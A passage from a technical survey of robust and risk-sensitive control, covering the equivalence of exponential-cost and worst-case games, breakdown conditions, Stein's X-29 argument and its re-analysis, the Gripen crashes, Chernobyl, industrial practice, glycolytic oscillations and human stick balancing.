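The opponent now chooses a probability model and incurs a penalty based on how detectable the change is. Shifting the mean of $w$ by $m$ gives a relative entropy of $m^2/2\sigma^2$ and a penalty of $m^2/(\theta\sigma^2)$, or $\gamma^2m^2$, as in the original game. The worst model also raises the variance of $w$ from $\sigma^2$ to $c\sigma^2$, but that doesn't affect the best $u$.

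Rearranging the equation gives a guarantee for every true model. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* uses a bound of this form to argue that risk-sensitive controllers perform acceptably when the nominal model is wrong. With $x=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\gamma^2=2$, the average cost of the robust input is at most $2.05+4D(Q\|P)$. If the true mean of the disturbance is 1, then $D$ is 1/2 and the bound is 4.05. The actual average is 3.22, compared with 3.50 for the ordinary input $-x/2$. If the true mean is $-1$, the disturbance helps, and the robust input does worse, averaging 1.89 compared with 1.50 for the ordinary input.

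An ordinary optimizer with a pessimistic belief would choose the same input as the robust controller. At $\gamma^2 = 2$ the opponent chooses $w = x/3$. An optimizer that expected this disturbance would minimize $(x+u+x/3)^2+u^2$ and also choose $u=-2x/3$. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, prove that this equivalence holds over many steps for linear-quadratic problems. The decision maker solves the original optimization problem with distorted forecasts in place of the nominal ones. Because the distortion can depend on the state, it covers errors in the dynamics as well as external disturbances. For instance, expecting $w = x/3$ is the same as believing that the state would grow by a third without control.

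The reasonable amount of distortion depends on the data. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show that the penalty on relative entropy acts as a Lagrange multiplier on a fixed entropy budget, so a designer can set either one. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, choose the amount by asking which alternative models the available data could rule out. Suppose the disturbance may have a constant bias of a third of its standard deviation. After 36 independent observations, the best test between bias and no bias is still wrong 16 percent of the time, so it makes sense to guard against this bias. After 400 observations, the test is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

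Measuring model error by relative entropy automatically excludes some errors. Hansen and colleagues point out that, in continuous time, an alternative model with finite relative entropy can change the drift of the process but not the intensity of its noise.

### The breakdown point

When $\gamma^2 < 1$, the opponent in the one-step game gains more from a large $w$ than it loses through the penalty on $w$, so its payoff is unbounded for every $u$. The expected exponential cost is likewise infinite for every $u$ when $\theta\sigma^2 \geq 1$, because $e^{\theta w^2/2}$ then grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density shrinks. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) uses the term "neurotic breakdown" for a level of risk aversion at which no policy has a finite cost.

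The formula for $u$ can still return an answer when the condition $\gamma^2>1$ fails, so a designer has to check the condition separately. At $\gamma^2=0.75$, for example, it returns $u=-1.5x$, which carries no guarantee. (This value solves a different game, in which the disturbance comes first and the controller sees it.) For problems with many steps, Zhang and colleagues give a matrix version of the condition. If it fails at any step because of a negative eigenvalue, no state-feedback controller can achieve the requested gain bound or degree of risk aversion.

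Longer horizons break down sooner, because a disturbance goes on causing cost after it arrives. Take the plant $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$ and add $x_t^2+u_t^2$ to the cost at each step. If $P$ is the coefficient of the squared state in the cost still to come, one step further back it becomes

$$1+\frac{\tilde P}{1+\tilde P}, \qquad \tilde P = \frac{\gamma^2P}{\gamma^2-P},$$

and the condition at each step is $\gamma^2 > P$. Starting from $P=1$, one step requires $\gamma^2$ above 1, two steps above 1.71 and an endless horizon above 2. A level of caution that is feasible for one decision may therefore be impossible for a sequence of them.

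A particular controller can break down before the problem does. Without risk aversion, the best steady gain for this plant is 0.618, meaning $u=-0.618x$, and its worst-case squared gain is 3.62. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) gives the exponential cost of a fixed linear controller in closed form, which for this plant with unit noise is

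$$-\gamma^2\ln\left(1-\frac{P_K}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

per step, where $P_K$ solves a Riccati equation for that controller. With the gain at 0.618, this cost rises only to 3.48 as $\gamma^2$ falls to 3.62, but below 3.62 it is infinite. As Zhang and colleagues note, the cost can stay finite right up to the edge, so an algorithm that adjusts the gain step by step may cross it without warning.

At the other extreme, only a gain of 1 keeps the cost finite for every $\gamma^2$ above 2, and it cancels the whole state at each step. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to keep $\gamma$ somewhat above its minimum: the controller at the minimum may be too sensitive to modelling errors to use.

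Breakdown can occur only when costs can grow without limit, because a bounded cost keeps the exponential criterion finite at every level of risk aversion. For bounded costs, *Robust Decentralized Control of Coupled Systems* (2024) shows that the criterion tends to the ordinary average as risk aversion goes to zero and to the true worst case as it goes to infinity.

### Robustness as optimization of another objective

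A robust controller is usually suboptimal for the nominal average cost, but the equivalence shows that it can exactly maximize a different objective, the expected value of $-e^{\theta C/2}$ under the nominal model, with no allowance for model error. Any behaviour maximizes some objective invented to fit it, but this result is not trivial because $e^{\theta C/2}$ is a fixed, increasing function of the original cost $C$.

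Observing a controller or an AI agent in one setting therefore cannot show whether it dislikes risk, distrusts its model or holds a pessimistic belief. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* gives an economic example, based on a model of household saving fitted to US data. A household that values next period's consumption at 0.9971 of this period's and distrusts its income forecasts saves exactly as much as one that values it at 0.9995 and trusts its forecasts. The two households would still price risky assets differently.

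Changing the problem can also distinguish a risk-sensitive controller from a worst-case one. In the one-step problem with $\theta=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, both apply the input $-2x/3$. If the noise variance rises to 1.8, a risk-sensitive controller with fixed $\theta$ changes its input to $-0.91x$, and at a variance of 2 it breaks down. A worst-case controller designed for a fixed $\gamma^2$ of 2 still applies $-2x/3$ at both variances.

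### Limits of the equivalence

The match between exponential costs and a single worst disturbance depends on quadratic costs, linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Suppose instead that $w$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so that its variance is unchanged. For $x=3$ and $\theta=0.5$, the input that minimizes the exponential cost is $-1.77$, whereas the game with $\gamma^2=2$ gives $-2$. The relative-entropy game still matches the exponential cost exactly, because its opponent changes the probabilities of $+1$ and $-1$. Moehle shows that for linear plants with other convex costs or noise distributions, planning against one well-chosen disturbance gives a lower bound on the exponential cost and a useful heuristic. In a simulation of a battery supplying an uncertain load, this heuristic reduced the risk of very bad outcomes with a negligible effect on the average.

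The equivalence also concerns the optimal controller for a known model and does not show how hard that controller is to learn. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that bounds on the extra cost incurred while learning cannot be compared directly between risk-sensitive and H-infinity control, because the two settings measure cost differently.

Many controllers usually satisfy a given worst-case bound, but only one of them is the risk-sensitive controller. In the one-step problem at $\gamma^2=2$, every rule $u=-kx$ with $k$ between 0 and 4/3 keeps the worst-case gain at or below $\sqrt2$, including $k=0$, which does nothing. Only the midpoint, $k=2/3$, minimizes the exponential cost with $\theta\sigma^2=1/2$. As the bound tightens, the range narrows to between 0.79 and 1.04 at $\gamma^2=1.1$ and to the single value 1 at $\gamma^2=1$. In their work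 on the two Riccati equations, Doyle and colleagues showed that, in general, the controllers that meet a bound form a family parameterized by a free stable transfer function. Setting that parameter to zero gives the central controller, which has maximum entropy.

This equivalence has no direct counterpart for the structured errors that $\mu$ handles. *Robust Policy Optimization in Continuous-time Mixed H2/H∞ Stochastic Control* (2022) describes the controllers that meet the bound $\gamma$ as those that stabilize the plant against every stable perturbation of size up to $1/\gamma$, whatever its structure. In the game, the opponent is penalized only for the total energy of the disturbance and can distribute that energy across the channels in any way. Each fixed scaling in D–K iteration gives another game of the same kind with different penalty weights, but the exact $\mu$ condition limits each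 error block separately, which a single penalty on total energy cannot do.

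## Aircraft, accidents and industrial practice

The best-known attempt to trace one of these limits in hardware concerns the X-29, an aircraft Grumman built for the US military and NASA. The two X-29s made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) argued that Bode's integral explains why nobody could design a controller for the X-29 that met the usual requirements.

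An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. When the nose rises, lift increases and pushes it up further. Designers accept this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and wastes lift. The X-29's designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speed. But the point where lift acts moves sharply backwards as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so the X-29 was far more unstable below that speed. Its unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, which means that a deviation doubled every 0.12 seconds.

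Stein estimated the frequency up to which each part of the loop could be trusted: about 120 rad/s for the sensors, 100 for the aerodynamics, 70 for the actuators, and 40 for both the computers and the bending fuselage. He took the lowest figure, 40 rad/s, as the available bandwidth and 3 rad/s as the performance bandwidth. The finite-bandwidth formula then gives a peak sensitivity of 1.73 (Stein's figure is about 1.75), which guarantees a phase margin of only 33 degrees. When he turned the idealized curve into a realizable loop, its best phase margin was 35 degrees, short of the required 45. Loops measured in flight looked very similar to his. Several design teams had failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because the programme relaxed the requirement.

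This argument has a gap, because a peak of 1.75 doesn't guarantee 45 degrees of phase margin but still allows it.

### The X-29 and X-59 re-analysed

Grauer checked the calculation in 2025 against six detailed linear models of the X-29. The models cover three flight conditions, each with the main digital controller and the simpler analogue backup. The estimates in the table come from the finite-bandwidth formula, using Stein's two bandwidths and each model's unstable pole.

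| Mach number, controller | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Estimated peak | Peak in model | Gain can fall / rise by (dB) | Phase margin |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|:---:|---:|
| 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 9.6 / 13.5 | 49° |
| 0.26, analogue | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 6.6 / 20.1 | 46° |
| 0.70, digital | 2.86 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 8.6 / 8.1 | 45° |
| 0.70, analogue | 3.05 | 1.37 | 1.7 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 39° |
| 0.90, digital | 5.12 | 1.61 | 2.7 | 6.8 / 5.0 | 35° |
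| 0.90, analogue | 5.18 | 1.62 | 2.0 | 4.3 / 6.4 | 35° |

As Stein described, peaks generally rise and margins shrink as the aircraft becomes more unstable, and the two most unstable cases have the phase margins of 35 degrees he predicted. But the peaks are up to two thirds higher than the formula suggests. The digital controller at Mach 0.70 also shows the gap in the argument, since it has a peak of 1.8 and still just meets the standard margins.

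Part of the discrepancy comes from the assumed performance bandwidth of 3 rad/s. When Grauer fitted Stein's idealized curve to the digital controller at Mach 0.90, he got a performance bandwidth of 12.6 rad/s and an available bandwidth of 30.2 rad/s. With those values the formula gives a peak of about 2.6, close to the true 2.7. The analogue backup at the same speed has about half the performance bandwidth and a lower peak, as expected from the trade-off, but it tolerates a loss of gain less well.

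Grauer also found that 40 rad/s was a reasonable figure, but that Stein had given the wrong reasons for it. The first structural vibrations were at about 70 rad/s, according to NASA documents. The computer ran at 80 Hz but alternated between two sets of control laws, so each ran at 40 Hz, which was still fast enough. The main limit was an actuator lag at 20.2 rad/s, which the control law partly offset.

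To show this, Grauer built up the analogue loop at Mach 0.70 in stages. With only the basic controller, actuators and airframe, the fitted available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s. Adding the pitch-rate sensor and the filters that suppress structural vibration reduced it to 16 rad/s. A lead network, which advances the phase of the signal, then raised it to 40 rad/s. The integral of $\ln|S|$ was 9.587 at every stage, which is $\pi$ times the unstable pole, so the controller had changed how the amplification was distributed over frequency but not its total.

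Grauer concludes that available bandwidth depends partly on the control law, whereas Stein treated it as a property of the hardware alone. But they measure somewhat different things: Stein's definition is the frequency up to which the real loop stays close to its design, while Grauer's figure describes the shape of $|S|$ in a model assumed to be correct. A lead network can reshape the modelled loop, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the airframe.

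The practical criticism is harder to answer. Stein believed that a quick calculation at the start would have spared the design teams years of argument, but they could easily have argued about which bandwidth to use in it. Before a control law existed, an engineer would probably have taken the 20 rad/s actuator lag as the available bandwidth, and the formula would then have predicted a peak of 3.0 for the X-29 instead of 1.7.

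Grauer also tested the approach on the X-59, a NASA aircraft designed to produce a quieter sonic boom. Its largest unstable pole is about 3.1 rad/s, half that of the X-29, but its structure also starts to vibrate at about half the frequency, near 33 rad/s. It uses the same type of actuator as the X-29, which suggests an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. For performance bandwidths from 1 to 10 rad/s, the formula predicts a peak between 1.5 and 2.2 in the most unstable condition. Across 203 flight conditions, the detailed models were generally less robust than this approach implied, with peaks reaching about 2.5. Fitting two versions of the idealized curve to a single flight condition gave available bandwidths of 15.7 and 31.1 rad/s.

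The X-59's gain and phase margins were nevertheless acceptable after engineers replaced the generic military requirements with lower ones suited to its mission. Grauer concludes that Stein's calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, and he prefers conventional margin calculations and simulation for that purpose.

The X-29 also shows how a better model can improve performance. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, report that uncertain models and the aircraft's severe instability had led the designers to favour stability and robustness over handling. Engineers then corrected the models using flight-test data and used them to retune the controller for better handling.

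### The Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is unstable below the speed of sound. Stein put its divergence rate at about half the X-29's. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, early in its test programme. Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, a museum account, reports that investigators found the pilot and the control system were working against each other. The same pilot lost a second Gripen over Stockholm in August 1993.

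The official investigation of the second crash, Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), attributes both accidents to faults in the control system. In the second, during an air display, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right while leaving a slow, steep turn. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and could not keep up with the commands, so the aircraft's response lagged further and further behind the stick and the pilot's corrections came at the wrong time. Within about 2.5 seconds the pitching motion was too large to stop. The pilot ejected, and the aircraft fell on an island in the middle of the city without killing anyone.

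Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, a name that seems to blame the pilot. This pilot had exceeded the display's limits on height and angle of attack, but the investigators concluded that every Gripen had a flaw that let a pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) similarly attributes most severe pilot-induced oscillations blamed on pilot error to aircraft behaviour that misleads the pilot.

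Saab's engineers already knew that such commands could make the aircraft stall, but they had judged the margin sufficient because they did not expect anyone to fly that way. Simulator tests had reinforced this belief, because test pilots moved the stick much less in the simulator than in the air. One pilot's measured stick activity during landings was 7 in the simulator and 24 in flight, in similar turbulence. The nominal model therefore assumed a gentler pilot than the real one. The cockpit had a warning for saturated control surfaces, but it was delayed by about a second and appeared only after the aircraft was out of control.

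### Saturation as a separate limit

A limit on the speed of a control surface is not part of the linear theory behind Bode's integral. Its effect depends on the size of the command. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, give an approximation for a sinusoidal command of amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$, when the surface can move no faster than $V$. If the surface is heavily saturated, it moves back and forth at constant speed, and its extra phase lag is

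$$\arccos K, \qquad K = \frac{\pi V}{2A\omega}.$$

A command that requires a control surface to move at 2.2 times its maximum speed produces a phase lag of 45 degrees. That equals the phase margin that Saab's engineers describe as typical for the Gripen in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997). The amplitude of the surface's motion also falls to about 71 percent of the commanded amplitude, which is a second danger on an unstable aircraft because the loop needs a minimum gain to remain stable.

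An unstable plant with a limited input has states from which no control law can recover it. In the plant $\dot x = px + u$, with $p > 0$ and an input no larger than $U$, once $x$ exceeds $U/p$ the term $px$ is larger than any input the controller can apply, so $x$ keeps growing. Stein simulated his X-29 loop with a limit on the speed of the control surfaces. The loop overshot small commands by about 100 percent and then settled, but it diverged when a command was only slightly larger than the smallest one that reached that limit.

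A flight experiment by students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in 1997 separated the two effects. Klyde and Mitchell describe how three pilots flew an aircraft whose computers could imitate other designs. Two of the imitated designs handled well and nearly identically, one because of its own aerodynamics and the other only because feedback was stabilizing a very unstable airframe. The experimenters then lowered the maximum speed of the simulated elevator in steps, from 157 degrees per second to 10.

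With the naturally stable airframe, no pilot reported an oscillation even when the elevator was limited to 10 degrees per second, though the handling became worse. Every reduction in the limit led to at least one divergent oscillation with the unstable airframe, and at 20 degrees per second a safety pilot had to take over. Yet without the limit, the elevator had needed to move faster than 20 degrees per second less than 10 percent of the time.

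Stable aircraft can also run into trouble. On its first flight in 1959, the X-15 rocket plane developed severe pitch oscillations just before landing, with its control surfaces saturated. Klyde and Mitchell found that the standard linear criteria rate the aircraft as not susceptible to such oscillations.

Gradual testing can miss the problem too. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press) describes tests of a backup system for the F-14 fighter that cut the maximum speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team approached a tanker aircraft in stages and found the handling excellent to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, the fighter pitched up so violently that it rose above the tanker's tail. In a later test with the same result, instruments showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled just before contact,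 when he switched from following the tanker's fuselage to aiming at the basket.

Stein connected saturation to his main argument by treating it as a loss of available bandwidth for large commands. On that view, designers could make the Gripen safer by assuming a lower bandwidth, but sensitivity would increase because of Bode's integral, and he expected the improvement to be limited. Saab found a remedy with smaller drawbacks. Its engineers added software that reverses the control surface almost as soon as the command reverses, even during saturation, and lets fast, small corrections bypass its filter. Klyde and Mitchell note that this adds some delay. FlightGlobal reported that the new software had 11 such filters and also limited stick commands as the surfaces neared their maximum speed. By 1996 Saab had delivered 30 production aircraft.

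The Gripen crashes are therefore good evidence that saturation is dangerous, particularly on an unstable aircraft. They only weakly support a limit on sensitivity, because better treatment of large commands made the aircraft usable even though the airframe remained unstable.

### Chernobyl

Stein's other main example is the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. At low power, this type of reactor was unstable because more steam in its cooling channels strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. (Stein suggests that water is a better moderator than steam, but in this reactor graphite is the moderator and the water mainly absorbs neutrons.) Because of this instability, operating rules banned sustained running below 700 megawatts of thermal power, compared with a normal output of 3,200.

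In Stein's account, the operators were preparing an electrical test when an oversight let the power fall to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods, until six to eight remained in the core when at least 30 were required. They also switched off several automatic shutdown circuits. When the test began and the steam fraction rose, the controller inserted its three available banks of rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. From the final rise in power, Stein estimated an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 rad/s, which means the power was doubling in less than half a second.

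Stein based this account on notes from a 1986 seminar and accepted responsibility for any errors in his simplified interpretation. The account leaves out a flaw in the rods. Their lower sections were made of graphite, and when a rod entered from its fully withdrawn position, the graphite displaced water from the bottom of the core. Inserting the rods could therefore increase the reaction there before reducing it. The shutdown system was thus slow and could also act in the wrong direction at first, as plants with a right-half-plane zero typically do.

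The accident supports Stein's warning that a controller with limited authority can stabilize an unstable plant only within a certain region. It doesn't test Bode's integral. Stein calculated no sensitivity peak for the reactor, and its estimated pole was only about a third as fast as the X-29's. A different core, better rods or shutdown circuits that operators couldn't disable might each have prevented the explosion. Stein blamed the designers for relying on written rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable region.

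### What a collection of cases leaves out

Stein chose his examples to persuade control engineers to teach basic limits alongside abstract mathematics. He had worked at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software, so his account of the design teams' disputes is valuable, but it is one participant's explanation of why they happened. The lecture influenced teaching. In an introduction to the published version, Åström recalls young researchers who had thought that only controllability and observability mattered, and says that Lund University made the lecture part of all its courses in control design.

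Dramatic failures are not representative of unstable systems. *Positivt innehåll* (1994), an article in the Swedish Air Force magazine FV-nytt, summarizes a parliamentary commission's report on the Gripen. The commission cited the F-16, the F-117 and the French Rafale as evidence that engineers could build good control systems for unstable fighters. It also offered an explanation for the Gripen's problems that is unrelated to sensitivity. Foreign manufacturers had introduced difficult technologies one at a time, whereas the Gripen combined an unstable airframe, a small control stick, digital controls and movable forward wings in one project. Saab had also taken over much of the control work from a more experienced American company. This doesn't make an unstable aircraft easy to control, but it means that crash counts would not measure the effect of instability.

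Hindsight is another problem, because Stein chose 40 rad/s after he knew that the design teams had failed, and Grauer's work shows that many other values would have seemed reasonable. The flight experiment with the imitated airframes avoids both problems, because its designers chose the conditions beforehand and kept the handling nearly the same while changing the airframe's stability. However, the experiment was small, and pilots differ. In a later simulator study, six of the seven pilots who flew the unstable design with a limit of 20 degrees per second lost control. The seventh, who used the gentlest control of the group, flew it twice without difficulty.

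### Why simple controllers remain common

Most industrial control loops use PID control, which adds terms proportional to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Model predictive control is well established in refineries and chemical plants. It uses a model to plan a sequence of inputs within stated limits, applies the first, and plans again at the next step. In a 2017 survey by Tariq Samad, members of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control rated PID highest for practical impact, with model predictive control second and robust control near the bottom. The ratings are opinions from a small group and do not show why engineers choose one method over another.

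Robustness alone cannot explain PID's popularity, because PID control guarantees no particular margin. A badly tuned PID controller can bring the Nyquist curve as close to $-1$ as any other controller can. A simple structure can still improve robustness. On Skogestad's distillation column, two single-loop controllers tolerated input errors better than a controller that inverted the model, though one designed with $\mu$ did better than either design.

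The aircraft examples suggest a reason that has more to do with the work of checking a controller. The X-29's designers used advanced synthesis methods early on, but the control laws that flew were built around proportional and integral terms with lead networks, and engineers adjusted the gains for each flight condition. The X-59 uses a similar arrangement. Such a controller has few parts, and an engineer can see what each one does. The Gripen investigators, by contrast, reported that the aircraft's control laws were so complex that they were difficult to review fully.

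Redundant hardware is another reason to keep controllers simple. A safety-critical aircraft runs several copies of its controller and compares their outputs, so that a majority can overrule a faulty copy. Each copy reads slightly different sensor values. Stein points out that if the controller also estimates the plant's parameters, these differences can accumulate until healthy copies disagree by more than any fixed threshold. Integral terms and switching logic cause the same problem. Engineers can force the copies to share data, but the communication hardware must be extremely reliable, and a design error common to all copies still goes undetected. For this reason, the X-29 carried three analogue backups with very basic control laws.

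Habit probably plays a part, since engineers keep using what they know how to tune and repair. But the spread of model predictive control shows that industry will adopt a more demanding method when the benefit is clear, as it is in a plant with many interacting variables and firm limits on its inputs. The low rating for robust control also understates how much the concern for robustness influences practice. The military requirement of 6 decibels and 45 degrees is a robustness specification, and engineers apply it whether or not they use H-infinity synthesis.

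## Trade-offs in evolved biological regulation

The mathematical limits apply to any living system that fits the models they were derived for. There is much less evidence on whether natural selection has pushed organisms close to those limits.

### Glycolysis

Cells break down glucose by glycolysis, a chain of reactions that produces ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. The early steps consume two molecules of ATP per glucose, and the later ones produce four. In the 1960s biochemists found that the concentrations of chemicals in this chain can oscillate in yeast, and they have disagreed ever since about why. Some think the oscillation saves energy, and others think it is an accident of evolution.

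Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argued that it is a side effect of a trade-off. Their model has two variables, the ATP level $y$ and a pool of intermediate products $x$:

$$\dot x = \frac{2y^a}{1+y^{2h}} - \frac{2kx}{1+y^{2g}}, \qquad \dot y = -q\,\frac{2y^a}{1+y^{2h}} + (q+1)\frac{2kx}{1+y^{2g}} - (1+\delta).$$

The first fraction is the rate of an early enzyme, PFK, and the second is the rate of a late one, PK. The cell consumes ATP at the rate $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a disturbance in demand, and the normal ATP level is 1. The other symbols are:

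- $q$, the ATP invested for each unit of net production, which is 1 in glycolysis;
- $k$, the speed of the intermediate reactions, which rises with the amount and efficiency of their enzymes;
- $h$ and $g$, the strengths with which ATP inhibits PFK and PK;
- $a$, which describes how much PFK depends on ATP as an ingredient, also 1 in glycolysis.

When PFK speeds up, it burns more ATP immediately, but the pathway produces more ATP only after the intermediates have passed down the chain. The ATP level therefore moves in the wrong direction first, which is typical of a right-half-plane zero. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways*, Siami, Motee and colleagues (2017) trace this difficulty to the sum $x + y/q$. PFK removes $q$ units of $y$ for each unit of $x$ it adds, so it cannot change this sum directly. If ATP is held constant, deviations in the sum grow at the rate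 $k/q$, which is also the location of the zero.

The unstable pole comes from ATP's role as an ingredient. Without inhibition, a drop in ATP slows PFK, which later reduces ATP production further.

To find the steady-state error, note that both reactions then run at the same rate $r$, so net ATP production is $(q+1)r - qr = r$. This has to match the demand, $1+\delta$. Near the normal level, PFK's rate changes by $a-h$ per unit of ATP, so $(a-h)\Delta y = \delta$ and

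$$\left|\frac{\Delta y}{\delta}\right| = \frac{1}{h-a}.$$

Stronger inhibition of PFK reduces the error, but only up to a point. The two poles of the linearized model add up to $q(h-a) - k - g(1+q)$, and stability requires this sum to be negative. Every stable setting of $h$ therefore satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\Delta y}{\delta}\right| > \frac{q}{k+g(1+q)}.$$

At the limit, the pathway starts to oscillate. The table gives the linearized results for $q = a = 1$ and $k = 3$.

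| Inhibition of PFK, $h$ | Inhibition of PK, $g$ | Fall in ATP if demand rises 10% | Peak of $\lvert S\rvert$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 5% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.3% | infinite (oscillation) |
| 4 | 1 | 3.3% | 3.6 |

A cell can reduce the minimum error by raising $k$ or $g$. Raising $k$ from 3 to 6 halves the minimum error when $g = 0$, but the cell has to make more of the intermediate enzymes or better ones. Raising $g$ requires a more complex PK enzyme that responds to ATP. Chandra and colleagues call the combination of low error, stability and low enzyme requirements "robust efficiency".

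The error bound assumes inhibition of constant strength $h$. A more elaborate controller could have a smaller steady-state error, but the zero still limits its performance. With $k=3$ and $g=0$, the zero is at 3 and the pole at 0.65, so the peak of $|S|$ is at least 1.55 for any linear controller that acts through PFK. The response of ATP to demand must also reach at least $q/(k+qg)$ at some frequency. Siami and colleagues derive the same limit for the nonlinear model near its normal state, and find that the trade-off gets worse as the chain of intermediate reactions gets longer.

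### What the yeast experiments tested

The model predicts trouble when $k$ is low. Chandra (2013), in *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems*, tried to create that condition by growing yeast on ethanol instead of glucose. Fluorescent tags on two of the intermediate enzymes were on average 17 and 29 percent dimmer in these cells. Chandra then switched the cells to glucose, added cyanide to stop them from using oxygen, and measured the fluorescence of NADH, another molecule in the pathway, every three seconds.

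Some ethanol-grown cells oscillated briefly before settling, and the share rose to about 30 percent when Chandra and colleagues starved the cells first. Cells grown on glucose did not oscillate. No cell kept oscillating, even after heat shock or amino-acid starvation, and the team concluded that intact single cells are robust.

This fits the prediction, but the two groups of cells differed in more than $k$. The ethanol-grown cells had lower enzyme levels and faced a larger disturbance, because they suddenly received glucose that the control cells already had. The tags also measured the amounts of two enzymes rather than the reaction rate $k$.

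Other laboratories have seen sustained oscillations in single cells. Chandra's thesis describes a 2012 experiment by Gustavsson and colleagues in which about 40 percent of isolated cells kept oscillating within a certain range of flow rates and cyanide concentrations. Chandra used the fastest flow that did not dislodge the cells, and that flow may have been outside that range. Dodd and Kralj (2017), in *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, found sustained oscillations without cyanide. They also showed that changes in the cell's acidity drive the changes in NADH, a mechanism that the two-variable model leaves out.

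More detailed models can also contradict the simple one. Chandra later added NAD⁺, a second molecule that the pathway both consumes and regenerates. The model was most robust when the pathway regenerated as much NAD⁺ as it consumed, as it does in yeast, although Chandra had expected the model to become more stable if the pathway regenerated more than it consumed.

Cell extracts oscillate more readily than intact cells. According to *Reconstruction of a Self-sustaining System of Oscillating Glycolytic Reactions in Artificial Microreactors*, an extract oscillates only if the yeast first exhausts its glucose and then starves, and the extract receives sugar at a constant rate. The first two conditions resemble Chandra's procedure for obtaining a low $k$. But the initial concentrations of enzymes and sugars also matter, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of $k$ either.

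### Balancing a stick

The delay bound can be tested on a person balancing a stick on a fingertip. If all the stick's mass is at the top, the unstable pole is $p = \sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ now stands for gravitational acceleration and $L$ for the stick's length. With a delay of $\tau$, the peak of $|T|$ is at least $e^{p\tau}$. For a delay of 0.2 seconds, this minimum is 1.9 for a 1-metre stick and 3.5 for a 25-centimetre one, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

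Stein used Bode's integral to reach the same conclusion, assuming that a person can control movements reliably up to about 2 Hz. The minimum sensitivity peak is then 2.2 for a 1-metre stick and rises steeply for sticks shorter than about 45 centimetres.

The delay is uncertain. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, take 0.3 seconds as typical and consider 0.2 unrealistically fast, but they report no measured trials. Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, measured an average delay of 0.23 seconds by blocking people's view of the stick for half a second and timing their first correction once they could see it again.

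Milton and colleagues began with 66 students and ended with six experts, who had practised for 10 to 85 days. All six could keep a 39-centimetre stick up for four minutes while seated. Two managed this with 32 centimetres, and nobody could balance a stick shorter than 20. A uniform stick falls like a point mass at two thirds of its length, so with a delay of 0.23 seconds the theory gives:

| Stick length | $p\tau$ | Minimum peak of $\lvert T\rvert$ |
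|---:|---:|---:|
| 39 cm | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| 32 cm | 1.56 | 4.8 |
| 20 cm | 1.97 | 7.2 |

Experts therefore fail somewhere below a $p\tau$ of 2, the value that Åström and colleagues gave as the limit for any controller.

Suppose a person balancing a stick reacts only to its angle and angular velocity as they were $\tau$ seconds ago. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the shortest stick such a person could balance as $\tfrac34 g\tau^2$. That is 39 centimetres at a delay of 0.23 seconds, and 36 centimetres at 0.22 seconds, the shortest delay that Milton's team measured. The two experts who balanced 32-centimetre sticks must therefore have used more than these two delayed signals. Acceleration is the other signal that would help, but people are poor at seeing it, so Milton and colleagues think the experts learned to predict the stick's motion.

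Kovacs and colleagues had 27 novices balance a simulated stick with a computer mouse while the software added delays of up to 0.3 seconds. For most of them, the shortest manageable length grew roughly as $\tau^2$. Because $p$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt L$, they failed at about the same value of $p\tau$ whatever the delay. All of them needed a stick longer than the theoretical minimum, which can be balanced only if the feedback gains are exactly right. Tolerating a 10 percent error in the response to angle requires a stick about 2.4 times that minimum length.

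Leong and Doyle show that watching a point below the top of a stick while balancing it adds a right-half-plane zero if peripheral vision doesn't reveal the rest of the stick. Looking halfway down multiplies the minimum peak of $|T|$ by 5.8, whatever the stick's length. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a 1-metre stick, the minimum rises from 2.6 to 15. Halving the stick's length and watching its top would raise it only to 3.8.

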